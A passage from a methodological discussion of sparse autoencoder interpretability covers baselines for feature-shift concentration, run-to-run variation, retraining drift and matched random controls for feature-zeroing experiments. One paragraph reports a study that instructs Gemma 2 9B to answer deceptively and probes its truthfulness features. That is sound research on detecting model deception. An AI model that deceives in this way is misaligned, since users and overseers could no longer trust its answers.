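Features that are inactive in both models inflate concentration, and small changes near a threshold can switch features on or off. Some features also fire often and strongly, while others fire once in a hundred thousand tokens. All three effects concentrate a shift in a few features, whatever caused the shift.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning scales all features equally. If it multiplied every activation by 1.1, each feature's shift would be a tenth of its average activation, and the 100 most active features would account for the same share of the total shift as of the total activation.

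Random noise has a similar effect. If noise changes every active feature by the same average amount and leaves inactive features at zero, a feature's mean absolute difference is proportional to how often it fires. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, imitate real firing rates with a log-uniform distribution, which runs from about 3 tokens in a million to 1 token in 16. With these rates, the most active fraction q of the features holds the following share of the shift:

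C = (1 − 10^(−4.3q)) / (1 − 10^(−4.3))

The table applies this to a dictionary of 28,672 features, the size Zhang and colleagues used. The last row adds features that fire on every token.

| Firing rates | Top 100's share of a shift caused by noise |
|---|---|
| All features fire equally often | 0.35% |
| Log-uniform | 3.4% |
| Log-uniform, but 60 features fire on every token | 26% |

The number 60 is hypothetical, but it shows that noise alone could produce the reported 25 per cent. Whether noise does so depends on how active the actual dictionary is, which is easy to measure.

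In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed SAE exaggerates a change in activations. They encoded the activations of Qwen3-1.7B before and after training and compared the difference between the two reconstructions with the true difference. After SFT, the reconstructed difference had 1.9 times the squared length of the true one, and the cosine between them was only 0.32. After reinforcement learning, which changed the activations less, the figures were 3.0 and 0.26. Much of the reconstructed change was therefore not in the direction of the real change.

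Three baselines would show how much of a measured concentration is specific to the training:

- **Activity:** the share of total activation that the 100 most active features hold in the original model.
- **A random disturbance of equal size:** the concentration after adding to each original activation a random vector as long as the real difference on that token. Using the real difference from some other token would be a stricter version, because it keeps the directions in which the model tends to vary.
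- **Unrelated fine-tuning:** the concentration, and the list of top features, after SFT on another subject with the same number of examples, the same number of updates and answers of similar length.

Under these baselines, the shift would look more concentrated in SAE features than in raw dimensions even if training had done nothing selective. Noise that affects all raw dimensions equally gives the top 1 per cent of them about 1 per cent of the shift. With the log-uniform firing rates, the same calculation gives the top 1 per cent of SAE features 9 per cent.

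The same reasoning may explain why the shifts from worked examples and from SFT overlapped much less in the raw dimensions. When all shifts are nearly equal, small chance differences determine which dimensions rank highest, so two lists of top dimensions can differ even if the underlying changes are alike.

### How far apart two identical training runs end up

Chen and colleagues also asked how much of a measured change would differ if the same training were repeated. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, using 900 examples and 29 updates of a LoRA adapter, close to the roughly 32 updates in the LIMO training. Besides the run they wanted to assess, they did four more with the same data and settings but different random seeds.

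They ran every model on 500 excerpts of general text and encoded the last token of each at layers 14 and 22, with fixed TopK autoencoders trained on the original model. For each pair of features, one from each layer, they averaged the product of the two activations and kept the 10,000 pairs with the largest averages. The distance between two models is

D = 1 − (pairs on both lists) / (pairs on at least one list)

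A distance of 0.06 means that about 310 of the 10,000 pairs differ. The table includes DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

| Training | Distance between two runs | Distance from the original model | Runs further from the original than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
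| SFT with LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| SFT of all weights, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 updates, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly had an effect beyond run-to-run noise. Chen and colleagues later raised the number of LoRA runs on Qwen to 20, and all 20 were further from the original model than any two were from each other. The number of runs limits how strong this evidence can be. If SFT had no effect beyond noise, the original would be like one more run, and with k runs, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the outlier. The probability that the original is the outlier would then be at most 1/(k + 1), which is 1/5 with four runs and 1/21 with 20, however large the gap. This comparison is impossible with a single fine-tuned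 model.

Chen and colleagues also found that the effect of SFT exceeded the noise when they compared average SAE codes, their closest measure to feature shift, and when they compared raw activations without an SAE. The effect still exceeded the noise when they replaced the trained encoder with 32,768 random directions, although in that test the noise was measured between GRPO runs. The signature is real, but it isn't evidence that the trained features are the right units for describing the change.

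The difference between two SFT runs with identical settings was more than half as large as their difference from the original model. Some features on a list from one run may therefore be missing from a list from another. Repeating the LIMO training with several seeds would show how many of the top 100 features recur.

The changes that recurred had no obvious link to calling functions. Chen and colleagues found that, among the pairs that SFT dropped but the original and all the GRPO models kept, 63 per cent of the weight involved a single layer-22 feature. That feature responds to numbers, whitespace and markup and fires on most tokens. The layer-14 features that lost the most weight respond to boilerplate and function words. The change was therefore concentrated, but in general features. However, this test used general text, which gives function-calling features little chance to fire, and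 the same test on function-calling prompts was too noisy to detect even the effect of SFT.

Much of the concentration was there before training. In the original model, the top 1 per cent of the layer-22 features in the graph received 42.7 per cent of the total weight, compared with 41.6 per cent after SFT and 42.9 per cent after GRPO. Randomly reassigning the weights among the pairs gave about 33 per cent. A researcher who examined only the GRPO model could easily have attributed its above-chance concentration to the training.

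Dictionary size can also distort such figures. When Chen and colleagues counted the top 1 per cent of the whole dictionary instead, the share rose from 71 per cent in the model with 1.7 billion weights to 84 per cent in one with 8 billion. But the larger model's dictionary was twice as wide, so its top 1 per cent contained twice as many features. Measures that do not depend on width showed no such rise.

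### Why GRPO left no detectable trace

GRPO taught the model its task, raising accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53 to about 89 per cent. SFT raised it to 64 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. GRPO also shifted the activations, on average by about 60 per cent as much as SFT did. But on the graph measure, the GRPO models were no further from the original than from one another.

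The measure's sensitivity to tiny changes is probably part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that building the graph on a different type of GPU, with identical weights, moved it by 0.030 to 0.037, presumably because slight differences in rounding reorder the pairs near the cutoff of 10,000. This shift is as large as the distance between two training runs, so any change in the weights, however small, might produce a distance of about 0.035. That would also explain why the distance after DPO hardly grew between 12 and 60 updates. If so, about two fifths of the distance after SFT on Qwen is a change the runs share, and the rest is noise.

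The GRPO runs varied in length from 100 to 300 updates, and one used a different reward. These differences increase the distances between runs and make an effect harder to detect. The comparison could also miss a change shared by all the runs if it replaced fewer than about 12 of the 10,000 pairs beyond the usual noise. The shift that Du and colleagues found in roughly ten features after reinforcement learning might be such a change. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result a non-detection and do not claim that GRPO has no effect on the features.

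### Retraining an autoencoder on an unchanged model

Some researchers retrain an autoencoder at each checkpoint of a training run. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) takes this approach and relies on activations changing only gradually between checkpoints. Features keep their index numbers if each autoencoder starts from the previous one, but the autoencoder's extra training alone can change their directions.

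*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code that anonymous researchers released in August 2026 for a paper under review, isolates the drift caused by retraining the SAE. The researchers retrained the original model's SAE with the usual recipe on activations from the same, unchanged model, so any drift in this "null step" must come from retraining. They compared it with the drift along five real training sequences, one with SFT and four with reinforcement learning.

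At layer 18, with JumpReLU autoencoders, they report a share of 95.1 per cent, or 91.3 per cent after correcting for features whose directions did not move. The release gives no formula for this share, but its description suggests that it is the drift in the null step as a percentage of the drift between real checkpoints. If so, retraining on an unchanged model reproduced more than nine tenths of the drift that would otherwise have been attributed to training. The correction matters because features that did not move lower the average drift, and their number can differ between the null and real sequences.

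These two percentages come from one layer and one activation rule. All the real sequences used the same series of model checkpoints, so the repeated runs measure variation in SAE training but not in fine-tuning.

Continued drift is to be expected, because an SAE's directions settle much later than its reconstruction error. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs with different seeds on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the agreement between the SAEs' directions kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to an average best-match cosine of 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training, the reconstruction can look finished while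 the agreement is still within 1.5 per cent of the random value.

A fixed SAE avoids this problem because it always gives the same code for the same activation vector. In the four-feature example, the activation vector (4, 2) gives feature 1 an activation of 3. If retraining turns that feature's encoder row by 10 degrees towards feature 2, the activation becomes 3.29 even though the model has not changed. The null step is therefore no reason to doubt the shifts that Zhang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues, Du and colleagues or Chopra measured, since they all used fixed SAEs.

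Crosscoders need a separate null test. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* reports one in which both sides of the crosscoder received activations from the original model. None of 12 crosscoders produced a feature that counted as specific to one side when the activations were identical. When the two sides instead used separate halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the comparison between the original model and one trained with GRPO. A crosscoder can therefore find many "model-specific" features in a single model if the activations on its two sides come from different text.

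### Changing the prompt but not the weights

Features also shift when only the prompt changes. Mei and Ma (2026) tested this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* with 27 SAEs from eight language models. They wrote variants of 1,000 prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", and compared the active features at the end of the unchanged part. The overlap in the table is the intersection ratio that Galichin and colleagues used, applied to two prompts instead of two models.

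| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active features | Newly active features |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.38 | 46% |
| Distracting task in front | 0.36 | 49% |
| Added instruction, such as to restate the request | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format wrapper, such as the label "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 50% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 20% |
| Word replaced by one of the same type | 0.78 | 13% |

One unrelated sentence in the prompt replaced nearly half of the active features. Du and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.716 after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, and Galichin and colleagues found 0.1 to 0.5 between base and chat models on the tokens where the two differed most. The models and SAEs differ, so the comparison is rough, but a large change in which features are active does not show that the weights have changed much.

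To find features that responded consistently, Mei and Ma kept those that moved in the same direction in at least four of five variants, then selected up to 20 that moved most for each prompt and type of change. The lists for different types of change had an average overlap of 0.354, or about 10 shared features for lists of 20. Random lists of 20 drawn from the 400 features that moved most would share about one. So many of the same features respond to quite different changes, partly because all the variants end in the same phrase and therefore start from similar active features.

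Features selected for different types of prompt change can also have similar effects on a later computation. Mei and Ma trained a simple classifier on the SAE features to recognise harmful prompts, then measured how much each feature contributed to changes in the classifier's score. When prompts were changed in one way, the features selected for that type of change accounted for 43 per cent of the total contribution in Gemma 3 4B and 56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Features selected for a different type accounted for 33 and 44 per cent, about three quarters as much.

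### Does the overlap between worked examples and SFT reflect mathematics?

Mei and Ma's results make it more plausible that the 57 per cent overlap between the features shifted by worked examples and those shifted by SFT comes partly from features that shift under many changes. Putting two long LIMO answers before a problem changes its context much more than one unrelated sentence does. The similar overlaps for mathematics, programming and health conversations also fit this explanation, but they would occur too if each dataset shifted its own features both as worked examples and through SFT.

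The direct control is to replace the two LIMO examples with unrelated text of the same length, keep the problem that follows, and count how many of the 100 features this prompt shifts most are also among the 100 that SFT shifted most. An overlap near 57 would mean the examples' mathematics had contributed almost nothing. An overlap of 10 would be good evidence that SFT and worked examples act on the same task-related features. Worked examples on another subject, written in LIMO's style, would then help separate the effect of mathematics from that of writing "Wait" and checking each step.

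Zhang and colleagues' three datasets also allow a test that needs no new training. The published overlaps are between the features shifted by a dataset's prompts and those shifted by SFT on the same dataset. The same comparison could be made across datasets, for example between mathematics prompts and SFT on health conversations, which would give nine overlaps in total. If the features are specific to the task, the three matching pairs should overlap more than the other six.

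Some evidence already suggests that the predicted features are not all general ones, meaning features that move under any change. The predicted features forecast which subjects would change in accuracy much better than the same subjects' activations did without feature selection. A list of only general features would probably not have done so well, but a mixture of general and mathematical features could have.

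### Untrained models and random dictionaries

Even a well-calibrated shift is hard to interpret if the dictionary's features mean little. Heap et al. trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights had been randomized, either entirely or everywhere except the word embeddings, so the models retained little or nothing learned from text. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each SAE, and Heap et al. tested whether the descriptions identified the tokens on which each feature fired. The scores were often close to those for trained models, especially in the larger models. They fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

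A random network can preserve patterns that are already in the text. If it gives the token "=" a consistent vector, an SAE can learn a feature for that token, and a language model will reasonably label the feature mathematical. Heap et al. found a difference between random and trained models that the scores did not capture. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. It would therefore help to report how many different tokens activate each shifted feature, along with its label.

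Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. They combined 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. With log-uniform firing rates, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent in an easier version where all features were equally common. If real dictionaries also favour frequent features, a change in a rare skill might appear as small shifts in several common features, or be lost in the reconstruction error.

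Ordinary SAEs trained on real activations from Gemma 2 2B scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 for editing facts in the model. SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.87 and 0.73. This restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. When the directions could not move, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the SAE explained much less of the variance.

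Korznikov and colleagues say their results are a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. If a random dictionary and a trained one get the same score, the score doesn't show whether the trained features are good or bad. The claim about SFT could be tested in the same way, by repeating the LIMO measurement with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. If the random dictionary's top 100 features also accounted for about 25 per cent of the shift, the concentration would reveal little about which features SFT had changed.

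## Choosing random features that make a fair comparison

The zeroing experiment, like the measured shift, needs a baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that zeroing the most shifted features ruined the Qwen model's ability to do mathematics, while zeroing random features did little. But if they sampled the random features uniformly from the whole dictionary, which is the simplest method, nearly all of them were inactive while the model did the mathematics, and zeroing an inactive feature has no effect.

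### Why most random features do nothing

On an average token, a random set of k features contains k × L0 / m active ones, where m is the size of the dictionary. The Qwen dictionary has 28,672 features. With an assumed L0 of 100, the number of active features in a random set of 100 is

100 × 100 / 28,672 ≈ 0.35

On about 70 per cent of tokens, such a set contains no active feature, so zeroing it leaves the model's activations unchanged if the experiment keeps the reconstruction error. On another 25 per cent, the set contains exactly one active feature, so zeroing it removes one of a hundred active features.

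Choosing the most shifted features also selects for active ones. A feature can shift only if it is active in at least one of the two models, and a large average shift usually means that it fires often, strongly or both. If each of the top 100 features fires on 30 per cent of mathematical tokens, zeroing them removes an average of 30 active features per token, 86 times as many as zeroing the random set. A random set would need about 8,600 features to remove as many. The comparison therefore partly tests whether active features matter more than inactive ones, which is not in dispute.

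A single random draw can also mislead in the other direction. If 60 features in the dictionary fire on every token, about one draw in five will include at least one of them, and that draw may do far more damage than the other four.

A random feature is a weak control if it is inactive on the test inputs, because suppressing it then changes nothing. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a network that recognises aircraft and chose eight features with a visible theme, such as landing gear or cabin windows. Suppressing one of them throughout an image lowered the network's score for the correct aircraft by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.000 for a random feature, though the network never changed its answer. Both figures are relative to the unedited reconstruction, so reconstruction error does not explain them. However, Sharma used the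 images on which the chosen feature was most active, and a random feature out of 8,192 was probably inactive on most of them.

Sharma also blurred the region of the image around the spot that activated a chosen feature. This lowered the score by 4.5, while blurring a random region of the same image lowered it by 1.1. Blurring a random region always removes something, so this ratio of about four is more informative than the much larger ratio between the features.

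The same thing happened in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where a simple classifier recognised actions from SAE features. Zeroing the 50 features with the largest weights lowered its accuracy from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent, whereas zeroing 50 random features gave an accuracy of 19.2 per cent.

### What the control should match

The usual minimum is to zero the same number of random features, but the calculation above shows why that isn't enough. A fair control should also match how often, how strongly and where in the text the features fire, and the size of the total vector removed by zeroing them.

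Firing frequency has to be measured on the text used in the test. A feature for legal language might fire on 5 per cent of web text and never on an algebra problem, so a control matched on web text can still fail to fire during the experiment. One matching method pairs each target feature with a control whose frequency rank lies within a fixed distance, called a caliper. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used this method to compare one quarter of the features in each dictionary with the rest. Before matching, the average frequencies of the two groups differed by 0.715 standard deviations.

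| Largest allowed difference in rank | Features that found a partner | Remaining difference in frequency | Gap in accuracy between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | | 0.715 | 1.59 points |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | 2.00 points |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | 2.07 points |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | 2.45 points |

In this case, matching widened the gap. A stricter caliper also left more features unmatched, so the result covered fewer of them. Features only a few percentile points apart can still differ greatly in frequency. With the log-uniform firing rates that Korznikov and colleagues used, two features differ in frequency by a factor of 2.7 if they are 10 percentile points apart, and by a factor of 1.6 if they are 5 points apart.

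Features that fire more often also tend to be stronger when they fire. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, subtracted single features from a model's residual stream and recorded the length of each removed vector. The median length was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of the features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. A control feature that fires too rarely is therefore likely to be too weak when it does fire.

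Matching the features one by one still doesn't guarantee that zeroing the two sets removes equally long vectors. Zeroing two features with an activation of 3 and directions of length 1 removes a vector of length 6 if their directions are the same, about 4.2 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. Features that SFT shifted together may well point in similar directions, while random features are usually close to perpendicular. Zeroing the shifted set would then remove a longer vector even if frequency and strength matched perfectly, so the length has to be computed for the whole set.

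Controls need to be active on the tokens where the researcher zeroes them, because a feature's effect depends heavily on the token. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and measured the effect of the same features at several tokens. The choice of token accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variation in the results, more than the choice of feature and the choice of SAE combined. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sampled controls only from features that were active on the test questions and tried each one on up to ten questions where it was most active, which gave every control a chance to have an effect.

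The first token of a text has an unusually large activation. Noël reports that including it lowered the share of variance explained by one published SAE from 0.863 to −3.5. Editing that token could do damage that has little to do with the chosen features, so leaving it unedited in both conditions is safest.

### A comparison that changes sign

Noël also tested whether the rarest features of a trained dictionary affect a model's output more than features with similar firing rates in a dictionary of random directions. Which kind had the larger effect depended on the size of the removed vector. The table gives the typical effect of a trained feature divided by that of a random one, where the effect is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit.

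| Measure of effect | Trained relative to random | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence per unit of length removed | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

Both rows use the same features, controls and model. The trained features matter less than random ones by the first measure and more by the second. Neither interval includes 1, so a researcher could have published either result as statistically significant.

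For example, suppose that zeroing a trained feature removes a vector of length 4 and causes a divergence of 0.02, while zeroing a random feature removes a vector of length 10 and causes a divergence of 0.03. The trained feature's divergence is 0.67 times the random feature's. Per unit of length removed, the divergences are 0.005 and 0.003, so the trained feature's effect is 1.67 times the random feature's.

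Dividing by length is a rough correction. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so dividing once still makes the larger edit look more effective. A study of models for brain recordings, *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), shows how much the result can depend on the correction. Filtering the alpha rhythm out of the recordings changed the firing of SAE features 7.33 times as much as a sham filter did. When the researchers made both filters distort the signal equally, the ratio fell to 1.42. When they instead kept the original filters and divided the effects by a measure of size, the ratio was 1.32 with one measure and 0.28 with another. It is better to make the two interventions equally large beforehand than to correct for the difference afterwards.

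The Qwen experiment has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Suppose zeroing the shifted features removes a vector of length 40 and lowers accuracy by 40 points, while zeroing the random features removes a vector of length 0.5 and lowers accuracy by half a point. The two sets are then equally harmful per unit of length. But a half-point drop is within the noise even on 5,000 problems, so accuracy would appear to "stay high" when the random features are zeroed.

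### Matching the length of the removed vector

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a random control matched by vector length. They studied features that are active both when a model answers a question directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning. They subtracted these shared features at the position of the direct answer and measured how much the probability of that answer fell. For the control, they picked other features active at the same position, adding them in random order until their combined vector was about as long as that of the shared features, and subtracted those instead. They also tested removing the same number of features as in the shared set, choosing the most strongly active ones.

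| | Qwen3-8B on LogiQA | Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared active features, on average | 61.0 | 13.5 |
| Other active features, on average | 39.0 | 5.2 |
| Fall in probability, shared features removed | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Fall in probability, length-matched control | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Fall in probability, strongest features removed | 0.68 | 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their controls as close to zero, but in Llama the length-matched control had more than a third of the full effect. Only about five other features were active there, too few to match the 13 or 14 shared features in number and probably too few to match them in length. Another control, which sampled from the same small pool without matching length, lowered the probability by 0.195. That is roughly 0.04 for each available feature, compared with 0.03 for each shared feature. These effects do not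 add up exactly, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the shared features in Llama were special. The evidence for Qwen is much stronger, although a pool of 39 may also have been too small to match 61 features in length.

The same shortage could affect a test of fine-tuning if the most shifted features are also the most active ones, because no equally active features would remain for the control. A researcher can then test only the shifted features that have a match, and state how many were left out.

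In the last row of the table, removing the strongest features did about as much damage as removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter largely because they are strong. A similar test for the Qwen model would zero the 100 features most active on mathematics, whether or not they shifted. If that lowers accuracy as much as zeroing the 100 most shifted features, ranking features by shift adds nothing to ranking them by activity.

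### Building the control sets

For the model fine-tuned on LIMO, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Run the model on mathematical text that played no part in ranking the shifts. Record how often each feature fires and its average strength when it does.
2. Set aside the 100 target features and the next several hundred in the ranking, so that the controls are features that shifted little.
3. For each target, list the remaining features with a similar frequency and strength, and pick one of them at random. Use no feature twice.
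4. Compute the average length of the vector that the whole set removes. Discard the set if this differs from the target's by more than, say, 10 per cent.
5. Zero the targets and the controls on the same tokens, keeping the reconstruction error in both cases.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 can then produce as many control sets as the pool allows. Step 3 chooses at random because always taking the nearest match would give the same set every time. If each target has only five possible partners, any two sets will share about a fifth of their features, so the effective number of independent draws will be smaller than the number of sets.

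The controls should also go through any later selection that the targets do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) started from sets of 50 features, picked the ones that best changed a model's choice of verb, and applied the same search to random sets of active features. Without this step, only the targets would have benefited from the search.

### How many draws, and which statistic

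A rank test works for control sets as it does for repeated training runs. With B control sets, of which b do at least as much damage as the target set, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with three draws, 0.09 with ten, 0.048 with twenty and 0.01 with 99. The calculation doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, which is useful because a single feature can dominate it. Noël found that one feature, which makes the model write the letter "k", had 12 times the effect of the next strongest.

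Measuring a feature's effect in standard deviations from random controls is less reliable than ranking it among them, especially when most of the controls rarely fire. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training suppresses cultural knowledge, reports that one feature's effect was 36.9 standard deviations from that of 50 randomly selected features. The SAE had 8,192 features with 32 active at a time, so an average feature fires on only 0.4 per cent of tokens. If most of the 50 had almost no effect, their standard deviation would be tiny and even a modest effect would look extreme. Ranking the feature against 50 controls can give a p-value of about 0.02 at best.

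The most useful report would give the accuracy with nothing zeroed, with the targets zeroed, and the full range across the control sets, all on the same problems. Generating long answers to thousands of problems for 99 control sets takes a lot of compute. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a fixed worked answer takes less, because it needs only one pass through the text. It also avoids a distortion in final accuracy, which can make a small effect on each step look like the loss of a skill. If zeroing adds a 2 per cent chance of error to each of 20 steps, a third of the previously correct answers become wrong.

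### An effect that survives matching

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, carried out a test close to this procedure. It involved no fine-tuning. Gemma 2 2B had to solve four tasks from examples or rules in its prompt:

- find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of words and copy the word that followed it
- give the label that the prompt attaches to certain words
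- complete a rule about invented words
- translate a word in the format of the examples

Hoang and colleagues used 50,000 prompts for each task, all of which the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. They selected features that were active at the last token of at least 90 per cent of the prompts, and consistently across different kinds of prompt. This gave between 4 and 78 features, depending on the task and the SAE. They zeroed these features at that token, kept the reconstruction error, and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 control sets of the same size, whose features were active with similar frequency and strength. Each cell gives the accuracy with the selected features zeroed, followed by the average for the controls.

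| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labels | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

The Matryoshka type trains several nested dictionaries at once. Zeroing the selected features did more damage than zeroing the controls in all 12 combinations. In the most striking TopK result, zeroing nine features cut accuracy on the label task to 18.4 per cent, while zeroing the controls left it at 93.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The smallest gap was 4.2 standard deviations of the controls, for the label task with the ReLU dictionary.

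These controls lowered the model's score by 1.3 to 7.9 points, so the standard deviations are meaningful here. With the ReLU dictionary, the type Zhang and colleagues used, the controls caused between 13 and 40 per cent as much damage as the selected features. Drawing the controls uniformly would probably have hidden this effect, because nine random features from a dictionary of 65,536 would hardly ever be active at the last token.

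The controls probably did not match the selected features exactly in activity, because the selection rule takes nearly every feature that is active on 90 per cent of the prompts and must have left few equally active ones. A small difference in activity could explain part of the narrow gap on copying with the ReLU dictionary, but it could hardly explain a fall to 18.4 per cent. A small set of features can therefore be specifically important to a task, even when the comparison is demanding.

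*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself while researchers steer its activations. Zeroing 26 features associated with this behaviour reduced its frequency from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing 26 control features matched on activation frequency and strength raised it to 4.2 per cent. Because there was only one control set and the behaviour is rare, chance could explain much of the difference.

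### Features that a classifier can read but the model does not use

Matching also helps to separate what a feature responds to from how it affects the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively, subtracted 16 features at a time, and counted how often its answer switched between "True" and "False".

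Zeroing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe removed 13.9 per cent of the length of the residual stream vector and changed 6.1 per cent of the answers. Zeroing another 16, which ranked high both on alignment with the probe and on how sensitive the model's answer was to them, removed only 5.7 per cent of the length but changed 12.1 per cent of the answers. The amount removed therefore cannot explain why the second set had the larger effect. Zeroing random features changed 0.8 per cent of the answers, but this comparison is much less informative because Tiwari and colleagues matched the random sets only on the number of features.

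The researchers had chosen the more effective features partly by their influence on the answer, which gave those features an advantage in the comparison. The gap was narrower on statements not used in the selection. There, features that ranked high on both influence and alignment with the probe changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, and features that ranked high only on alignment changed 8.5 per cent.

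The mathematical labels in the Qwen study are the same type of evidence as a probe's reading, because they show only what a feature responds to.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that removing more features does not always do more damage. The share of changed answers rose to 31 per cent with 96 features removed, then fell to 10 per cent with 126, because the added features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. So Zhang and colleagues were right to test sets of several sizes, but each size needs its own matched controls.

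### Mathematical features that did not shift

If the control features are matched only on activity, most of them might respond to punctuation, common words or sentence structure. Zeroing the shifted features could then do more damage simply because they respond to mathematics, whether or not SFT changed them. Testing this requires a control set of mathematical features that are just as active but hardly shifted.

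| Result of zeroing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Shifted mathematical features do more damage | SFT mainly changed features that the model especially depends on |
| Both sets do equal damage | The model needs its mathematical features, and shift does not pick out the important ones |
| Unshifted mathematical features do more damage | SFT mainly changed features that are less important to the skill, such as those for style |

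The last result is quite possible. In their reinforcement learning study, Du and colleagues named some features as important to arithmetic, and none of these were among the features they named as having shifted most.

Finding such a set may be difficult. The labelling tests suggest that the Qwen dictionary has at most about 800 mathematical features, and many of them may be too weak to match the top 100. Shift also tends to grow with activity, so it should be judged relative to the feature's average activation. A feature that went from 2.0 to 3.0 has changed much more than one that went from 2.9 to 3.0. These two are equally active in the fine-tuned model but not in the original, so an experiment that zeroes features in both models needs a separate control set for each model.

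The mathematical labels should come from textbooks, exams and other sources as well as LIMO, so that features for LIMO's style are not mislabeled as mathematical. The type of content a feature responds to also matters. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, zeroed features that respond to a single word or number in six models. Zeroing a feature for a number lowered the model's score for that number by 0.522 on average, compared with 0.063 for ordinary nouns. If the shifted set contains many number features and the control contains mostly features for words such as "triangle" and "theorem", zeroing the shifted set could do more damage for that reason alone.

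Finally, the test is worth repeating without features that are active almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues left out the features that were shared on more than 90 per cent of questions. In Qwen3-8B the effect on LogiQA remained at 0.70, but in Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.20 to 0.06. A few general features had produced most of the effect in Llama, and such features could also have produced most of the drop in the fine-tuned Qwen model's mathematics performance.

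## Zeroing features compared with restoring their old values

Zeroing a feature removes its whole activation, including whatever the original model was already using. So even with perfectly matched controls, a zeroing experiment can show that the fine-tuned model relies heavily on the features that shifted, but not that the shift caused the gain in accuracy.

### Four interventions

Let x and x′ be the activation vectors of the original and the fine-tuned model on the same token, and fⱼ and f′ⱼ the activations of feature j. Each sum runs over the chosen features, and each formula leaves the reconstruction error in place:

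- **Zeroing:** x′ − Σ f′ⱼdⱼ
- **Averaging:** x′ + Σ (aⱼ − f′ⱼ)dⱼ, where aⱼ is the feature's average activation in the fine-tuned model
- **Restoring:** x′ + Σ (fⱼ − f′ⱼ)dⱼ
- **Adding the change:** x + Σ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ

The first three act on the fine-tuned model and the last acts on the original. The table shows the result of each for feature 1 on token A of the four-feature example. There, fine-tuning moved the activation vector from (4, 2) to (7, 3) and the feature from 3 to 6. The feature's average in the fine-tuned model is 5.

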